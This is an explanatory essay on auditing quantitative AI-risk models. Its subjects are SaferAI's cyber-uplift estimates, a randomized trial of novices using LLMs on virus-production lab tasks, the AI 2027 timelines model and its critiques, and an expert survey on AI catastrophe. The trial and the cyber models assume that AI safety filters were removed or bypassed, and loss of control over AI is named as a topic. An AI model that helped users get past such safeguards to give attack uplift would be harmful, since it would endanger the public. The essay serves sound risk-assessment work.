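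The simulated experts agreed with one another more than the human experts did. Five versions of one language model are likely to share its mistakes, so this agreement doesn't show that they were right. One of the five had a profile headed "Security Software Developer" that described a compliance officer. The simulated experts sometimes gave a lower uplift for a more capable AI, which contradicts their instructions, since the stronger AI could do everything the weaker one could.

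The human estimates had problems too. One expert gave a value three times lower than the baseline, apparently because they had overlooked it, and another gave the same answer for every task. The team also tested whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were further from the group's average. The correlation varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another, with a mean of 0.38. Some experts evidently took little account of how unusual their views were, though they could still be right and the group wrong.

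### Which factors drive the uncertainty

In the invented hacking model, the number of attackers accounted for 68% of the variance, so it was clearly the first thing to measure. For SaferAI's models, Murray and colleagues calculated how much the distribution of total risk would change if they knew each factor. They found that all four factors contributed about equally to the uncertainty, so even a perfect count of ransomware groups would leave most of it in place.

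With the AI of October 2025, the simulated experts' 90% range for yearly harm in the ransomware scenario runs from about $9 million to $1.7 billion. The human experts' distribution had an even heavier tail of extreme losses. The team suspects its method still understates rare catastrophes, because experts were asked for typical damage and a range around it.

The team advises against using the exact numbers for decisions but thinks the models can help with relative questions, such as which risks to tackle first. Such comparisons are safer within one scenario than between scenarios, because each scenario has its own unsupported baseline.

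In two of the nine scenarios, current AI appeared to reduce the risk. The team attributes this partly to the simulated experts' view that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. But it also found that the simulated experts gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than those in the baseline. Cutting off the high end of a skewed range lowers its mean, so the expected harm can fall even when nobody thinks AI makes attacks less likely.

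### What has aged since October 2025

In the cyber paper, "state of the art" refers to AI systems from October 2025 or earlier, and combines scores from two of them. The Cybench score comes from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the BountyBench score comes from an older OpenAI system because nobody had added newer models to that benchmark's public results. The team says this probably led it to underestimate current uplift.

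Scores can change quickly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released by February 2025, solved about 20% of Cybench. Later that year, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved about 55% of the Cybench tasks its developer ran. An advantage of SaferAI's method is that a reader can enter a newer score without asking the experts again. But when AI systems can solve nearly every task, a benchmark no longer distinguishes a good system from a better one, and the risk model's estimate cannot rise any further.

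The baseline data mostly come from the two or three years before the study, when the team believes few criminals used AI. Figures from 2026 would already include attacks that used AI, so adding the experts' uplift to them would count AI's effect twice. An analyst who wants newer data would have to either remove the AI-assisted attacks, which victims often can't identify, or stop treating the result as a baseline.

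Reports of individual incidents also need careful labels. Murray and colleagues cite cases from 2025 in which AI gave attackers meaningful help. These cases are good evidence that uplift exists, but estimating its size also requires knowing how the same attackers would have done without AI.

### Elicited estimates of biological uplift

Data on biological attacks are even scarcer. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025) reports a survey of 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters about large language models (LLMs). The median specialist put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people at 0.3%. That estimate rose to 1.5% if LLMs gained several hypothetical abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving. The question concerned the year 2028, according to the Forecasting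 Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*.

The 0.3% and the 1.5% are pooled figures, so neither has a single basis. The fivefold increase is not based on direct measurement, because the condition was hypothetical when the experts answered.

In their paper on method, Murray and colleagues point out that the lack of biological attacks in recent years puts an upper bound on the risk. But the bound is loose. If the true risk were 1.5% a year, there would still be a 47% chance of 50 years without such an epidemic, compared with 86% if it were 0.3%. Ruling out 1.5% with 95% confidence would take almost 200 years without one, far longer than the AI systems in question will be in use.

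The same paper describes 2025 work by Righetti, some of it with Halstead, that uses a more testable condition. They asked how much the chance of an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist would rise if AI enabled a further 10% of all science and engineering undergraduates to make a pathogen as complex as influenza. The effect on epidemics is still a judgement, but a trial could test whether AI improves students' laboratory skills that much.

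### A randomized trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial that ran from June to August 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading LLMs. The LLMs ran without their usual safety filters. Over eight weeks, participants worked alone on five tasks that together model the process of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence.

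The main measure was whether participants completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with LLMs did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% range from 0.24 to 2.62. The LLMs' effect was between about −10 and +7 percentage points. This is evidence against mid-2025 models raising the completion rate by ten points, at least for these tasks over eight weeks.

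So few people finished that the trial could detect only a very large effect, so its result isn't evidence that LLMs made no difference. By the usual formula, a trial with two groups of this size has an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to about 20%, a tripling. To detect a doubling, it would need roughly 250 people in each group.

Other results suggest that LLMs may help modestly. People with LLMs got further at 21 of the 22 stages that the researchers tracked. At growing cells, 69% of people with LLMs succeeded, compared with 55% of those without them, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. When Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks, they estimated that LLMs multiplied success on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.7 to 2.6. They chose this analysis after seeing the low completion rates, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

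The trial also gives reason to be cautious about benchmarks. The researchers note that leading LLMs were already beating experts on written tests of laboratory problem-solving. If those scores were enough to make a novice competent, far more than four of the 77 should have finished. Participants often struggled to get accurate answers from the LLMs, and both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource.

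Between the second and eighth weeks, participants who had LLMs became less convinced that the LLMs helped, while participants without them became more convinced that they would have helped. An expert who has never watched a novice use AI in a laboratory may likewise overestimate uplift.

### What the trial can replace in a risk model

Risk modelers can now use a measurement, labeled as research, instead of an expert's guess for the effect of mid-2025 LLMs on what novices can do in a laboratory. They should also include the measurement's wide range in their models. The trial, like SaferAI's cyber models, was based on the assumption that the user has got past the AI's safeguards, so a model of ordinary public access would need a further adjustment.

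The trial doesn't measure the model's other inputs, such as how many people want to cause an epidemic, whether they could equip a laboratory in secret, and how many people would die. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory, which made their task easier than an attacker's, but they had only eight weeks and no expert help. Experts or teams might gain more or less from AI than novices working alone, so applying the result to them, or to attackers working under different conditions, is an extrapolation.

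The trial also let researchers check forecasts of uplift against a measured result, which is rare in this field. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* found that superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate forecasts, predicted the results better than specialists in biosecurity or virology. One trial is a small test and the superforecasters' advantage could be partly luck, but the finding is a reason not to assume that the specialists' 1.5% is more reliable than a generalist's figure.

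After seeing the trial results, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, and their estimates moved closer together. They had also seen one another's forecasts, so they may have converged as much because of imitation as because of the evidence.

The forecasters also said they would expect the risk of an outbreak to double if a future trial found that LLMs multiplied novices' success in the laboratory by five. If smaller effects follow the same pattern, the risk rises with the uplift to the power of 0.43 (because 5^0.43 ≈ 2). The trial's pooled estimate of 1.4 would then multiply the risk by about 1.16, raising it from a baseline of 0.3% a year to about 0.35%. The top of the trial's range, 2.6, would raise it to about 0.45%. Only the 1.4 and its range were measured. The 0.3% and the link between skill and outbreaks are expert judgements,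 and the pattern is a convenient assumption, so the 0.35% should be labelled an assumption too.

The trial's own result also counts as research only for the LLMs it tested. Participants finished in August 2025, and the results came out in February 2026. An analyst who applies the result to a newer LLM is extrapolating, and has to explain why that LLM would help novices no more than the old ones did.

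## Auditing forecasts of AI timelines and catastrophe

Forecasts of when AI will automate research, or how likely it is to cause a catastrophe, have few inputs that a trial could measure, because these events haven't happened. An auditor using the three basis labels will correctly mark nearly every number "assumption", but that isn't very informative. The auditor can still check whether the stated reasons support each number, repeat the arithmetic, and find out which assumptions change the result.

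### The AI 2027 timelines model

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published AI 2027, a story in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. Numerical forecasts accompany the story, as the host explains in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an interview with one of its authors. In one forecast, *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) estimate when an AI company will first have a "superhuman coder". They define this as an AI that does the coding for AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The company must also be able to run 30 copies of it per human research engineer on 5% of its computing power.

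Their simpler method uses the "time horizon" measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. An AI with an 80% horizon of one hour succeeds at 80% of tasks that take a skilled person an hour. The method extends the trend until the horizon is long enough for a superhuman coder. The table lists the main inputs, labelled using the three earlier questions.

| Input | Value (80% range) | Stated basis | Label |
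|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon in March 2025 | 15 minutes | METR's result for Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Research |
| Time for the horizon to double | 4.5 months (2.5 to 9) | METR's trends: 7 months since 2019, 3.5 since 2024, 2.5 on one set of coding problems | Extrapolation |
| Acceleration | Chance of 45% (Lifland) or 40% (Jurkovic) that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | The recent speed-up, and a comparison with people | Assumption |
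| Horizon needed | Lifland: 10 years (1 month to 1,200 years). Jurkovic: 1.5 months (16 hours to 2 years) | Reasoning about how real work differs from METR's tasks | Assumption |
| Research speed-up from a superhuman coder | Lifland: 8.5 times (2.5 to 40). Jurkovic: 5.5 times (2 to 20) | A companion forecast | Assumption |

These horizons are in working time, so a year is 2,000 hours.

In mid-2025, a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a critique almost as long as the forecast. Lifland and his co-author Daniel Kokotajlo admitted several mistakes and paid titotal a $500 bounty. They still argued that a superhuman coder by 2027 was a serious possibility and that their model was the "least bad" available.

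### How the assumed acceleration sets the date

Going from 15 minutes to ten working years is an 80,000-fold increase, or 16.3 doublings. This would take 73 months at a steady 4.5 months per doubling, 114 months at METR's longer trend of 7 months, and 57 months at the trend since 2024. AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* defends a straight line on a graph as a good starting point for a forecast, but the choice of line alone moves this date by almost five years.

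If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the time for *n* doublings is

months = 4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ)

The next table applies both patterns to four values of the required horizon. It leaves out the research speed-up and some smaller adjustments, so its dates differ from the model's.

| Horizon needed | Steady doubling | Accelerating |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months (Jurkovic) | 45 months | 29 months |
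| 1 year (Kokotajlo, revised in 2026) | 58 months | 34 months |
| 3 years (Kokotajlo, before the revision) | 65 months | 35 months |
| 10 years (Lifland) | 73 months | 37 months |

Under the accelerating formula, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, in December 2028, whatever its starting value. If AI systems in March 2025 had managed only one-second tasks, they would reach the ten-year horizon after 42 months instead of 37. As *The practical value of flawed models* notes, much of titotal's critique concerns this curve.

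Lifland answers that the starting horizon and the chance of acceleration aren't independent, so anyone who enters a much shorter horizon should also lower the chance that growth is already accelerating. In May 2025, he changed the model so that acceleration becomes more likely as the horizon grows, which moved this method's median date back by five months. His answer is a reasonable defence of the formula over a limited range, but it doesn't explain the 10%.

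The reasons given for acceleration are also open to doubt. A faster trend since 2024 may be a one-time increase to a new steady rate. Lifland and Jurkovic also argue that, for people, moving from one-month to two-month tasks is easier than moving from one-day to two-day tasks, but they say it is unclear whether this applies to AI. They originally added that companies were releasing new models sooner after training them. Lifland and Jurkovic now call that argument mistaken, after titotal pointed out that earlier releases would make the true trend slower.

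METR's data can't settle the question either. When titotal fitted two different accelerating curves to the 11 data points, they fitted almost equally well, but one gave an infinite horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of a few months.

*Analyzing a Critique of the AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts* finds that much of the dispute is about how closely a model's graphs and calculations should match past data, and that the critic titotal sometimes demands too close a match. A forecast can reasonably depart from past data if something is about to change, but it then depends on the argument for that change, and the auditor should label that argument separately.

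### The horizon that a superhuman coder needs

Lifland first estimated that an AI able to do six-month tasks in a real company could probably automate large coding projects. He then raised the six months to ten years because METR's tasks lack some of the difficulties of real work, such as poor feedback, and because METR compared AI with competent people who weren't the best experts and didn't already know the code.

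A reader of the AI Futures Project blog objected that a software engineer may do only about ten years of actual engineering in a career, so an AI that reliably completed 200-year tasks would obviously be superhuman. The objection is fair if the horizon is taken literally. But Lifland's long horizons correct for the gap between METR's tasks and real work, so an auditor should record the six months and the multiplier of 20 as separate numbers. Both are assumptions, but researchers could test the multiplier by comparing an AI's performance on METR's tasks with its performance on real projects of the same length.

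Lifland's figure is about 80 times Jurkovic's. This puts their dates 28 months apart with steady doubling, but only eight months apart with acceleration. Readers who saw only the accelerating version could easily think the two forecasters nearly agreed.

### An error in the research speed-up

Another assumption in the model is that better AI speeds up AI research. Jurkovic guessed that AI tools were already making algorithmic progress 3% to 30% faster. In the model, this speed-up grows until a superhuman coder makes progress 5.5 or 8.5 times as fast as it would be without AI tools.

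titotal ran the formula backwards and found that it made AI progress in 2025 about 66% faster than in 2022, which is hard to reconcile with the 3% to 30%. In December 2025, Lifland and Jurkovic reported an error in the code. They had meant to apply the growth only to the part of the multiplier above 1. Halfway from 1.1 to 8.5, the multiplier should have been

1 + 0.1 × √(7.5 ÷ 0.1) = 1.87

but the code calculated

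1.1 × √(8.5 ÷ 1.1) = 3.06

The error changed the median date by about nine months. The correct formula can't fall below 1, so it would also remove most of the mismatch that titotal found.

An auditor who checked only the inputs would have missed this, because the forecasters intended the values 1.1 and 8.5. The speed-up also greatly affects the result. When titotal removed it from the original version of Lifland's preferred method, the median date moved four years later.

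### Adding up the gaps

Lifland gives more weight to the other method, "benchmarks and gaps". It starts from the date when AI matches the best humans on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and then adds the months needed to close each remaining gap between those tasks and real work.

Lifland and Jurkovic fitted a curve to past RE-Bench scores, which suggested that AI would reach this level in 2026. But the simulation draws its dates from ranges the forecasters chose themselves, not from the curve. Lifland's range runs from September 2025 to January 2031. He told titotal that the curve had informed the estimates. An auditor should therefore label the dates as judgements and treat the curve as background, as with the figure of 6% of security alerts in SaferAI's ransomware estimate.

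One of the gaps is the time AI will need to learn to work without automatic feedback. Lifland's estimate is six months, with a range of 0.8 to 45, and he multiplied three guesses to get it:

- Losing the ability to try many answers and keep the best one costs 1 to 18 months.
- This is 5% to 50% of the way to tasks that are really hard to evaluate, "so multiply by 2 to 10".
- Earlier progress will already have closed 50% to 90% of the gap, so multiply by 10% to 50%.

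The second line contains an error, because 5% of the way means multiplying by 20, not 10. If the three guesses are independent and lognormal, a multiplier of 2 to 10 gives a median of 4.2 months and a range of about 0.7 to 27 months. A multiplier of 2 to 20 gives exactly his published figures, a median of six months and a range of 0.8 to 45 months. The mistake is therefore in the write-up, and the estimate doesn't need correcting, but it is still an assumption because nobody has measured any of the three factors.

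Forecasters at the company FutureSearch filled in the same table of gaps. They allowed 18.3 months for working without feedback and 11 months for handling large codebases, for which Lifland allowed three. The medians for all seven gaps add up to about 75 months for FutureSearch, 43 for Lifland and 33 for Jurkovic. Schwarz's *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027* gives their overall medians as 2033, 2030 and 2028, respectively. Because everyone used the same table, readers can see which gaps account for the difference.

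*Comments on AI 2027* includes the objection that this way of forecasting has a poor record, since people tend to discover new gaps once AI has closed the old ones. The reply is that earlier benchmarks were more obviously far from what a superhuman coder would need. The model allows time for undiscovered gaps, which Lifland puts at 5.5 months and FutureSearch at 14.7, but nobody can trace such a number to anything.

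The last step, adjusting the models' results for outside influences such as geopolitics, has the least support. Lifland's final date after this adjustment is 2030 and Jurkovic's is 2028, but they publish no calculation for it. In December 2025, they added a disclaimer that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment".

titotal also found that a widely shared graph of the forecast didn't come from the model. Its caption said that each doubling got 15% easier, where the model used 10%, and Lifland agreed that the graph wasn't representative. Davies, in *AI 2027 misrepresents scientific reports*, makes the broader accusation that AI 2027 repeatedly cites reports that don't support its predictions. A general accusation like this doesn't show which numbers are unsupported.

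### New data or changed judgement

A revised forecast doesn't always reflect new information about the world, so the table sorts the main revisions to AI 2027's timelines by what changed.

| Revision | What changed | Effect on the median date |
|---|---|---|
| Diminishing returns to research effort (May 2025) | Structure | 13 months later |
| Acceleration more likely at longer horizons (May 2025) | Judgement | 5 months later |
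| Uncertainty about how much progress comes from software (May 2025) | Judgement | 3 months later |
| Error in the research speed-up (December 2025) | Code | About 9 months |
| Kokotajlo's required horizon cut from three years to one (2026) | Judgement | 2 to 7 months earlier, using the 2025 inputs |

The May effects apply to the simpler method. The estimate of 2 to 7 months is only a rough guide, because the team replaced the whole model in December 2025.

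None of these changes is a new measurement. Lifland credits his May revisions to Peter Johnson's suggestions about the model. Kokotajlo's cut counts as changed judgement even if impressive new AI systems prompted it, because no test shows what horizon a superhuman coder needs. A newer METR result that replaced the 15 minutes or the 4.5 months would be new data. A forecaster who updates both data and judgement at once should publish the effect of each, so that readers don't attribute the whole shift in the date to new evidence.

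### A survey of 272 experts on catastrophe

A survey doesn't usually have a formula to audit. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round Delphi study of 272 experts, run from September to November 2025. For each of 24 AI risks in their field, the experts divided 100 percentage points between five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. On average, they gave 18 of the risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe if organisations and governments added no further safeguards. The highest figure, for AI with dangerous capabilities, was 21.5%, and it fell to 12% with "pragmatic" safeguards.

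Experts in the study could explain each rating in writing but did not have to, and they saw one another's anonymous explanations before revising. Saeri and colleagues publish the data and excerpts from the explanations. Most of the excerpts give reasons to rate a risk higher or lower but don't justify a specific number. For example, one expert wrote that cyberattacks will be "a permanent fixture" of AI risk, which is a reason to expect attacks but doesn't explain why the chance of catastrophe should be 12% instead of 2% or 40%.

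The definition of catastrophe is a bigger problem because it covers different kinds of harm. An outcome could qualify by causing more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something intangible, such as democracy. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may have had different harms in mind. One expert's 20% could be for an expensive wave of fraud and another's for a pandemic, and the average of the two wouldn't be the probability of either. The scale also has a gap between "severe" and "catastrophic", so a loss of $50 billion fits neither category.

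The 95% interval for the 21.5% figure, from 16.9% to 26.4%, accounts only for chance variation in which experts took part. Saeri and colleagues describe their figures as summaries of belief, not real-world frequencies.

Readers also can't combine the figures. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. The risks overlap and probably have common causes, so the true combined chance could be far lower. The study had no question about the combined chance.

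In the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, participants made forecasts and tried to persuade one another. This should bring out more of their reasoning than an optional text box, although an auditor would still need to know which argument changed which number. Participants put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at roughly 3%. Saeri and colleagues say that estimates of catastrophe by 2030 from such exercises ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%, but the tournament's definition of catastrophe required 800 million deaths. Most of the gap between 0.35% and 21.5% could therefore come from the definition, or from who took part, since specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do.

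AI 2027's forecast is much easier to audit than either survey. *The practical value of flawed models* doubts the accelerating curve, so it sets the curve's probability to about zero in the published code and reruns the model. Nobody can test the 21.5% this way. Being easier to audit doesn't make AI 2027's forecast more accurate, and a survey of hundreds of people shows the spread of opinion far better than a model by two forecasters.

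### Labels for events that haven't happened

If nearly every number is an assumption, the auditor can make the label more useful by adding what kind of assumption it is.

An analogy compares the quantity with something observed elsewhere. For example, Lifland and Jurkovic compare AI with people who move on to longer tasks. The auditor should ask how the two cases differ and whether other comparisons support the opposite conclusion.

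A theoretical argument derives the number from general premises. For example, Lifland and Jurkovic mention the argument that a superhuman AI should have an infinite time horizon, so growth in time horizons must accelerate at some point. They aren't sure that the horizon would be infinite under METR's definition, or how relevant the argument is to the next few years. Even if the argument is right, it doesn't show how quickly growth would accelerate.

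A bare judgement rests only on the expert's sense of what is plausible. In the AXRP interview, Lifland recalls putting the probability of one detail of the story at "maybe 10% or 20% or something", because an AI's exact goal is hard to predict. The auditor can try other values and check the expert's record on similar questions.

The size of an effect needs its own label, separate from the case for the effect, as with Expert C's factor of 1.25. The case for accelerating growth rests partly on an analogy, but the 10% is only a judgement.

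The audit should also cover the model's structure. AI 2027 measures progress by time horizon and assumes that AI closes the gaps one after another and that research speeds up along a particular curve. Each of these choices needs its own line, reason and label. Lifland's largest revision in May, 13 months, came from a change in structure.

Finally, the forecaster can name in advance what would change each number. The examples below are suggestions, not commitments by the forecasters.

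| Number | Kind of assumption | Observation that would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 10% less time | Direction: analogy. Size: bare judgement | Eight doublings take about 36 months (steady growth) and not 26 |
| A superhuman coder needs a ten-year horizon | Bare judgement | An AI with a one-month horizon completes a company's real projects unaided |
| Research goes 8.5 times as fast | Bare judgement | A trial finds little difference between teams with and without a much better coding AI |
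| 21.5% chance of catastrophe by 2030 | Mixed and mostly unrecorded | Serious but smaller incidents turn out far rarer, or far more common, than the panel expected |

Four doublings of the horizon would take 18 months at a steady rate and 15.5 months with acceleration. Errors in measuring the horizon could easily hide a difference that small, so a claim after one year that new results confirm the accelerating curve is probably too strong.

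### What risk modellers dispute

In September 2026, Jackson, Raman and colleagues published *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, based on a workshop with 22 experts. The paper focuses on cyber, biological and similar weapons, and loss of control over AI. Some of its authors also worked on SaferAI's models, so they have a stake in the method, but they are frank about its weaknesses.

Participants doubted the value of more detailed models when data are scarce. A model with five inputs has ten pairs that might be correlated, while one with ten inputs has 45. Most models treat every pair as independent, which Jackson and colleagues say is rarely justified. AI 2027 avoids this mistake by giving its gaps a correlation of 0.7, but that number is another assumption.

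Workshop participants also disagreed about who should supply the numbers. Few people understand both a field such as virology and how AI works in practice. Skilled forecasters might do as well as these experts on some questions, but participants didn't settle whether forecasters can judge highly technical ones. Some wanted to test AI-simulated experts as a cheaper option. Jackson and colleagues warn that this would be circular, because an AI would be estimating the danger from systems like itself.

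The hardest problem is validating a model of an event that the model is meant to help prevent. The paper suggests testing parts of the model, for example with trials that measure how much AI helps novices. It also suggests checking whether the inputs rank in the same order of influence when different experts supply the numbers. A model could pass this second check and still be wrong, because a stable ranking shows only that the model is consistent.

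There was more agreement that the field needs several models instead of one. If models with different structures give similar answers, readers have some reason for confidence, as long as the modellers didn't all borrow the same inputs. If the answers differ, the comparison shows which structural choices matter. Two models may disagree widely about yearly damage and still rank three safeguards in the same order, and that ranking may be all a decision-maker needs.

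Participants supported keeping an assumptions log. They generally thought that new evidence, such as a much more capable AI or a new kind of attack, should trigger an update, and that updating on a fixed schedule wasn't enough. They didn't agree on how often to update. Naming an observation in advance would help, because the team would already have decided what counts as a reason to change a number.

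### Whether to give a number at all

Some critics think nobody should publish such numbers. A figure like 21.5% looks like a measurement, and people repeat it without the definition or the caveats. Jackson and colleagues warn that detailed models may give a false sense of accuracy. titotal doesn't mind rough models as an intellectual exercise, but objects when people present them as rigorous research and others base life decisions on them. He recommends plans that would work across a very wide range of futures. In Paté-Cornell's scheme, leaving out the numbers would mean stopping at the hazard or the worst case.

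The usual reply is that decisions imply probabilities even when nobody states them. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 billion and would halve the chance of a $100 billion catastrophe. If *p* is the chance without the safeguard, then on average it saves more than it costs when

0.5 × *p* × $100 billion > $1 billion

*p* > 2%

A government that rejects the safeguard as not worth the money is acting as if the chance were below 2%. If it never states that figure, nobody can challenge it. Lifland and Kokotajlo make a similar point when they ask what better model their critics would use. A plan that works in many futures doesn't avoid the problem either, because somebody still has to decide how much to spend on it.

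This reply is correct, but it justifies less than its supporters sometimes claim. The government's decision implies only that the chance is below 2%, and it doesn't imply even that if the government refused because it doubted the safeguard would work. The decision doesn't imply a figure as exact as 21.5% or a median date of 2030.

A team could therefore ask experts whether the chance is above or below 2%, and why, instead of asking for a precise figure. If they all say it is well above 2%, the decision is the same whether the best guess is 5% or 20%, and the auditor can concentrate on their reasons for thinking it isn't 1%. If they disagree about whether it is above 2%, averaging their answers would hide the one disagreement that affects the decision.
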